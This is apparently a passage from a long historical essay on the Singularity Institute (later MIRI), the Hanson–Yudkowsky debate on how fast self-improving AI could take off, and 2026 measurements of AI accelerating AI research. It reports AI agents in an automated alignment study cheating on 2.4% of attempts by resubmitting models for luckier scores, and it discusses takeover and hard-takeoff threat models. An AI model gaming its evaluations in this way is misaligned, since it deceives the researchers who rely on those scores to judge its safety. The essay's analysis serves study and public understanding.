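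He thought the Singularity could also be a catastrophe, depending largely on its speed. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff lasting years, which he associated with Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come with no obvious warning. He still considered bans on research futile. He wanted many people to work openly on amplifying human intelligence, so that thoughtful humans could keep up with events. He still worried that enhanced humans might be more dangerous than machines, and hoped to reduce that risk by spreading the benefits widely, so that no small group got far ahead.

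### The institute and the Summits

Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute was becoming better known. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers. In May, the institute organised the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford, with Kurzweil and Thiel. It held a summit every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. About 600 people attended the second, according to Reason (2007).

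The Summits brought attention, but not mainly to Friendly AI. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post from early 2013, describes speakers talking about whatever advanced technology interested them. The institute benefited from their presence even if they didn't share its views. At least one Summit talk led to careful work on the central argument, when Chalmers developed his 2009 talk into a 2010 paper.

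Having Kurzweil on the same stage also blurred the difference between the two camps. John Horgan recalled in Scientific American that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. The institute listed Kurzweil as a board member for several years, but a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had looked at the minutes concluded that for most of that time Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board.

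In September 2008 Kurzweil, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others founded Singularity University, hosted at NASA's Ames research centre in California (NASA 2009). It taught business people and students about new technologies and how to use them on large problems. It encouraged innovation, while the Singularity Institute, also in the Bay Area, feared the wrong kind of AI.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

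The institute also had internal disagreements. In 2008 it helped to pay for OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute, though he says he directed only OpenCog. That same year, Yudkowsky wrote that AI built on shallow insights would, by default, end up with the wrong values. The institute's support for OpenCog faded after a change of leadership, and it later decided that the project was outside its focus.

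In October 2010 Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. People influenced by the institute had been telling him that they hoped his project would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". The Scary Idea, as he put it, was that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he constructed one from four premises and replied to each:

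1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with no respect for them. He doubted this because human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, and he considered them robust.
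3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level. He thought it possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected a gradual path to that point.
4. A hard takeoff from an AGI without proven Friendliness would very probably end badly. He thought nobody could estimate this yet, because it depended on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experiment.

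He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a computer program applies to a physical machine only if our theories of physics are right, and those theories change. "Friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He suspected that any system able to think well with limited computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

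Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. People could then develop a theory from the results and decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Like the early Singularitarians who argued for speed, he thought people would die if speculative fears kept AGI from being built, since AGI could cure diseases.

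Goertzel's replies make disaster look less probable, but they don't do much to show that the probability is small. If a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening and would end in disaster half the time, the risk would be 25%, which is not "highly likely" but would be intolerable in almost any other technology. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, so his case for going ahead depends on the danger of going without AGI, and on early experiments giving useful warnings about later systems. Those experiments might be misleading, because an AI that behaves well at a toddler's level might not do so once it is strong enough to ignore its teachers.

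Hanson agreed with part of this for different reasons. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he doubted that one machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, or that a small secretive team could control it if it did. But he thought it likely that growth would speed up suddenly and that competition would produce machines whose values differed from ours. He didn't think this was worth trying to prevent, because our values also differ from our ancestors' and because he thought the world government needed to prevent it would be more dangerous.

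The institute's fullest answer came in a written exchange between January and March 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, said he had "the same complaint" that nobody had set out a formal argument. He wished that ten years earlier Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a paper like Chalmers's. He offered a recent paper of his own, which argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving by 2100, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper, which he called "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", but pointed out that it didn't argue for the Scary Idea.

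They also disagreed about goals. Muehlhauser thought that an extremely capable machine whose goal was to turn every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse would be unlikely to change that goal, much like Bostrom's maker of park benches. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would also rely on processes without explicit goals, and would probably drift away from such a stupid goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for its view either. He also gave no reason to think the machine would drift towards goals that include people.

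### Karnofsky and tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to the institute's case.

Karnofsky first accepted the institute's view that a small error in a superintelligence's goals could be fatal, and used it to argue against the plan to build a Friendly one. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of Friendliness and found no mistake, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The proof might be wrong or rely on the wrong definition of safety, as Wei Dai had pointed out regularly happens in cryptography. The AI might also have good goals but a false picture of the world. Karnofsky's underlying reason was that "complex plans usually fail when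 unaccompanied by feedback loops".

His second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its advice. Karnofsky called this kind of program a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. He thought almost all existing software worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness.

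He anticipated several replies:

- An AI that improves itself must be an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, stop, and produce a better tool.
- A tool would have to act in the world to collect data. It could use the data it already had and recommend collecting more.
- People would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security.

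Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If narrower systems transformed the world first, he argued, any theory written in 2012 would probably be useless, like a design for Facebook drawn up before the internet. He saw more than a 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would not matter. He concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it did have an effect, it would increase the risk.

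In June, Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He and Muehlhauser held that a tool would have its own dangers, and that comparing tools with other designs was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. An agent carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes was only one approach such researchers might take. Muehlhauser also thought that Karnofsky's first objection depended on his second, because the danger of a Friendly agent counts against building one only if there is something safer to build.

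A tool's explanations are harder to get right than the map example suggests. A tool's plan for curing a disease might have ten thousand side effects. Nobody could read about all of them, so the tool would have to choose which to mention. Choosing well requires predicting which effects people would mind, which is much of the original problem. A tool does let people ask more questions before they act, which gives them some of the feedback Karnofsky wanted if they are patient enough to use it.

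The general-purpose AI that reached the public in the 2020s began as something close to a tool for answering questions. Companies then had the same models carry out tasks, and by 2026 the models were often working as agents on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system need not start out as an agent. But he had mainly considered the race for power as a reason to turn tools into agents, and people also had the ordinary reason that agents save them work.

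Karnofsky's criticism of the institute itself was harsher. He argued that it had few achievements to support its belief that its members were unusually rational, and that it spent much of its time on things other than AI. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, or 22% of that year's budget. Supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky had heard both speak and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

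Muehlhauser conceded most of this in the comments. He said he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he arrived as an intern in 2011. He listed what had changed since, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and several people watching the bank accounts, and said these came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would do it hadn't succeeded either.

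The two sides were still talking in October 2013, when, according to Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next job was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

### Giving up the word

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a name it had yet to choose. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. Some accounts date the renaming to 2012, when the institute agreed to it.

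The immediate reason was to stop people confusing the two organisations. Muehlhauser added that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly on his website that the term had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's law. He advised readers to forget the word. Some researchers whom the institute had consulted also said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

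The sale was also part of the institute's shift towards research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, through the Summits, LessWrong and other programmes. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, now taught people to reason better. Muehlhauser described the new phase as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a Friendly AI team, and four people had just spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The institute also welcomed a new research associate, Bill Hibbard, who had criticised its vague definitions in 2003 and had now won its $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour.

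The institute remained open to building a superintelligence after it dropped the word "Singularity" from its name. Its 2013 mission statement put research first, followed by raising awareness and giving advice. The last item was to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", if that proved necessary.

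## How fast would self-improvement go? The argument from 2008 to 2026

A small group like the institute could plausibly build the first superintelligence if one program could improve itself from ordinary ability to superintelligence within weeks, on its own computers, but it had little hope if progress came from thousands of companies building on each other's work. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

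### A company called UberTool

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It spends millions improving them in private, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, but he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

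The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people rapidly build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

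Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A mouse made it easier to edit a document, but the human brain, which stayed the same, still did most of the designing of the next tool. An AI that improves its own thinking gets better at designing its next improvement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed what would let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. They agreed on many of the factors:

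- Winning once makes it easier to win again.
- Quality depends on a few crucial design choices and not on many small ones.
- Competitors learn little about each other's work, so they can't copy the leader.
- The leader doesn't need anything that the others make.

Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure what the term meant and didn't see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

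Hanson expected rapid change. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of the same size would produce an economy that doubled every few weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as companies traded and copied each other's ideas. He also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains.

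Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard for what an AI could do, and he relied on older cases. The first molecule able to copy itself led to all life on Earth, and human brains, only a few times bigger than chimpanzees' brains, gave one species control of the planet.

These cases can't settle the question because there are so few of them and they differ from AI in important ways. The first replicators, unlike an AI company, had no rivals that could read about their methods or buy their products. But farming and industry left the human brain unchanged, while an AI could redesign its own mind. Hanson accepted that the first kind of life seems to have eliminated every other kind. He thought later innovations had spread more evenly mainly because information leaked more easily, so his forecast depended on AI developers being unable to keep secrets. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person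 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

### From historical cases to rates of return

The last chapter of the debate book is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his claim as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He asked how much more thinking an AI can do after it uses its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms, and whether that gain shrinks from one round to the next.

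Yudkowsky's main evidence that the return on added intelligence need not shrink quickly was human evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, yet natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years. He reasoned that this growth would have stopped if each increase had brought much less benefit than the last. Natural selection also did this without getting any smarter, whereas an AI would use each gain in intelligence to find the next.

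This is evidence about how much larger brains helped our ancestors reproduce, which is different from how hard it is to design a better mind. Perhaps intelligence became more valuable because people had to compete with other intelligent people. Yudkowsky did not calculate a rate of return, but proposed that each side write down the possible curves so that people could use the history of evolution, chess programs and computer chips to rule some out.

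By then Hanson's focus on brain emulation was losing relevance, because machine learning was advancing much faster than brain scanning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change, revisiting Hanson's arguments and adding new ones in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Under the test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast, since a doubling takes about 23 years at the recent growth rate of about 3% a year.

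Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. If many people are trying to make money from AI, the slightly worse version will already be changing the economy. He thought the jump from chimpanzees to humans was a poor guide to AI progress, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to invent technology. An ability can improve suddenly when nobody has been working on it, but companies work on AI's useful abilities all the time.

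In discussions published in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that an AI ability might bring in little money until it crosses some threshold, and that regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was too late. Critics in those discussions thought he put too much weight on one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, and ignored how messy it would be in practice. They thought this messiness would create an intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare.

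Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding events on which their forecasts differed, but they found one. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind met it in July 2025. This result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure, so a neutral observer should double the odds they give his view, which is a modest change. DeepMind had reached the silver standard a year earlier, so here a slightly worse version did come first.

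### A model with one crucial number

Researchers now usually discuss the question with a simple model. It assumes that the supply of computer chips is fixed and that AI does all the research on AI software. Software capability means how much research the AIs can do on those chips. Let r be the number of times this capability doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Then:

1. For capability to double, the research total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
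2. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AIs do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for all later doublings to finish, counted from the start |
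|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | about 55 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | never |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | never |

The old speed explosion is the extreme case in which r is enormous, so that no doubling takes more work than the last. The model includes Hanson's objection that people make the easiest improvements first, because a lower r means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would run away requires r to be above 1 and stay there, but r could fall as the AIs approach the limits of what software can do on their chips.

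An r just above 1 would be hard to recognise for several years. With an r of 1.2, the AIs go through slightly more than two doublings in the first year, compared with exactly two if r is 1.

Researchers estimate r from historical data. If the total research on some kind of software doubled while the computing needed for the same result fell to a quarter, r was 2. Published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models have wide ranges, with values above and below 1. The ranges are wide partly because nobody has good records of how much research was done or a good measure of how much progress it produced.

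In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and Eth concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. Forethought called the model behind these rough guesses a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a critic complained that some of its inputs were themselves guesses by five employees of AI labs.

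### The shortage of computers for experiments

The simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to train AI systems to find out whether their ideas work, and this takes chips. The research group Epoch AI warns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need. The model also understates the case in one way, because it ignores that companies keep buying more chips.

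The speed of software progress may depend on the computing power available for experiments as well as on labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the compute for experiments stays fixed and labour grows tenfold, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast.

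With this in the model, each doubling of capability speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the whole series takes nearly fifteen years instead of 20 months. Doublings get shorter only if r is above about 1.8. But if each doubling also lets the AIs get twice as much from every experiment, for example because training becomes more efficient, the bottleneck disappears and the series again takes 20 months. Algorithms have become more efficient in the past, so some of this would probably happen, but the forecast depends heavily on how much.

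### Measuring how well AI does research

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI would become at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this skill on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. In a task like theirs, a researcher chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a collection of raw web text ten times as large, so that a small model trained on them predicts text in nine languages as well as possible. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a second AI, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement from programming ability. Each run has 40 hours of time on a single processor.

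Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the AI with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score and the AI needs 10, the AI has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

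The quality of the final results relative to the experts' has improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. The models have mainly become much quicker at reaching a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. It found none with an important component that was missing from the published literature. The most efficient runs mostly combined known methods. The human experts' submissions were no more original by this standard: 72% combined known methods, 20% followed standard recipes and 8% changed a known method. So the comparison doesn't show that people are more inventive than AI, or that AI can make the larger discoveries.

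The tests are also easier than real research in some ways, because every task comes with a quick and reliable score and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. They also noticed that the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check.

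Jaffe and Sherburn then entered their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that improving judgement alone would make AI progress speed up without limit from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because they assumed that the trend would continue, that it would apply to research run on thousands of processors, and that the skill of choosing problems would improve equally fast.

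They also tried a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep software progress accelerating by itself. For this to happen, each extra point on an index of AI capability must increase the effective amount of research by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated the actual increase at about 9%, but had left out judgement about experiments. When that judgement is included, a fully automated laboratory passes the 17% threshold for most plausible values of the remaining unknown. If a third of the research budget still goes to humans, the laboratory passes only for the more favourable half of those values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. On this model, a laboratory could automate most of its research without causing an explosion until it automated nearly all of the rest.

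### AI that works on alignment

Yudkowsky's old fear was that an AI would improve its abilities faster than anybody could make its goals safe. One way to prevent this would be to have AI do the safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents work on ten known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the others. The teams continued this for up to two days.

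The agents reduced all ten faults without much loss of general ability, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it worked, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

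Chen and colleagues also tested something close to the old idea of one AI preparing its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a test covering the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The training improved the successor's behavior, but the researchers did not try to make it more capable in this part of the work.

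All of this depended on having a test for each fault. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They expect harder faults to show up only in work that lasts for days, where experiments are slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than ability. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no reliable test. Even if no AI tried to deceive anyone, AI could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, leading developers to believe wrongly that the next system was safe.

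### What the companies report

The laboratories have also published figures about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more useful. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though people tend to overestimate such gains.

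Anthropic's tests of specific skills show where the gains are largest. In one test, the AI has to speed up a small model's training program as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Another test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, according to an AI judge that could see how the work had turned out. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

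OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still chose the priorities. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in to help in more than half of cases.

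These figures measure activity, some of which may not produce useful results. Anthropic found that when AI produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. If AI makes 80% of a job instantaneous and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job is only five times as fast.

### Is progress itself speeding up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment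 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly as follows.

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used for training. If the second grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
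2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing for experiments stays on trend, labour must rise by the square of that figure, so four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. It may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's figure. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had calculated in July that eight times as much code implied that each researcher was more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026), but some of his colleagues disagreed. These estimates aren't directly comparable, since Kwa's was a minimum and counted only the effect of coding agents.

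Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the speedup. When researchers get faster, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Under the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, labour alone must grow about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress. If computing power also doubles, labour needs only to double. Tadepalli concludes that, after allowing for the extra computing power, AI accounts for less than half of the speedup.

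Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies developed models trained to reason at length. At that point, AI still wrote no more than a small share of Anthropic's code. METR's comparison period starts at about the same date, so the speedup METR measured was in addition to the earlier one.

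Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement ("RSI") may be less than a year away, and noted that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that r is above 1. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that cheaper thinking could raise output once without making it grow faster afterwards. If AI has only added research labor, the pace could settle at the new level, or slow down as ideas get harder to find. In a runaway process, the pace would keep rising. One year of measurements isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

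### How the forecasts of 2008 have held up

Yudkowsky was right that machines able to do part of the thinking would differ from Engelbart's tools. AI now designs experiments, writes most of the code at a leading laboratory and helps to train its successors. In 1998, Hanson observed that better computers had not sped up progress in chips, because chips had become harder to design. But if METR is even roughly right, better AI has sped up progress in AI research at Anthropic, at least for a year.

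The setting is much closer to what Hanson expected. The AI that took part in this research came from companies with many customers and huge numbers of processors, and it improved over years in public view. No basement project has overtaken them. Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights also fits the work well. Anthropic says that most progress is incremental, and the best solutions in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests combined methods that other people had published. But Hanson was wrong to expect that emulated human brains would do the work, since nobody has emulated one.

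Neither of them described how unevenly AI would pass human ability. Yudkowsky expected one program to reach roughly the human level and then quickly surpass it. By 2026, AI was far better than skilled people at making a program run faster, somewhat more efficient than experts at choosing experiments, and still worse at deciding whether a result was due to chance. AI did not reach the human level on a single date, and the skills in which people are still ahead can hold back the rest. This has given people the intermediate period that Christiano predicted, although it may be short.

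It is still unclear whether one developer will pull far ahead, and Hanson's list of conditions gives a reason for concern. He expected information leaks to keep competitors close together. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and its staff use new models before the public can. In these respects it resembles UberTool, which kept its main improvements to itself. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic also sells its best tools to other companies, so its customers and rivals can use them to improve their own work.

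## From building superintelligence to asking for a halt, 2012 to 2026

From 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute stated on its tax forms that its main purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a video from about 2011, Yudkowsky still said that somebody had to build such an AI and that the institute would be the one to do it. By November 2026 the institute, now called MIRI, was planning a cinema advertisement against building superintelligence.

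### Mathematics first

In early 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, disagreed about who should build the first Friendly AI. Yudkowsky usually had in mind MIRI or something very like it. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never have to try, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit research group had much chance of building one first. Their compromise was the clause in the 2013 mission statement about building a superintelligence only "as necessary", as Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Muehlhauser kept the option open because he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until there was too little time to develop the mathematics.

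He also sketched an argument for funding that mathematics. If nearly everything of value lies in humanity's long future, and superintelligence will shape that future more than anything else, then making it turn out well is an extremely effective way to do good. This supports research on Friendly AI only if the research is the most promising way to get a good outcome. Muehlhauser considered this last premise the most dubious and the least explored, and MIRI later gave it up.

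Some of the work concerned how an AI could trust its own successors. Suppose an AI will switch on a redesigned version of itself only after proving that the new version's mathematics is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The AI could therefore approve only successors that use weaker mathematics than its own, and the mathematics would weaken with each generation. Researchers at a workshop in November 2012 made progress on a related problem by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano was still developing this result in October 2013, when MIRI's leaders discussed their strategy with three sceptics. Open Philanthropy published the conversation.

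Yudkowsky summed up the mission there as "just go do it", though not necessarily in MIRI's basement. One of the sceptics was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that a company such as Google had trained on data. Yudkowsky was happy with that if people understood the learning algorithm and it was used only to form beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about learned parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code.

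Another sceptic, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, thought statistical tests might give enough assurance. Yudkowsky answered that if a thousand independent draws from a barrel contained no failures, he would trust that the next draw had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that becomes superintelligent, because it can then do things it could never do during the tests. Steinhardt replied that a system that works at all must already be robust to many changes. He also thought that the more safety research people did, the later in an AI's development they could apply it.

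Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was preparing for a different kind of AI, which its builders would make safe from the ground up.

### The research programme that failed
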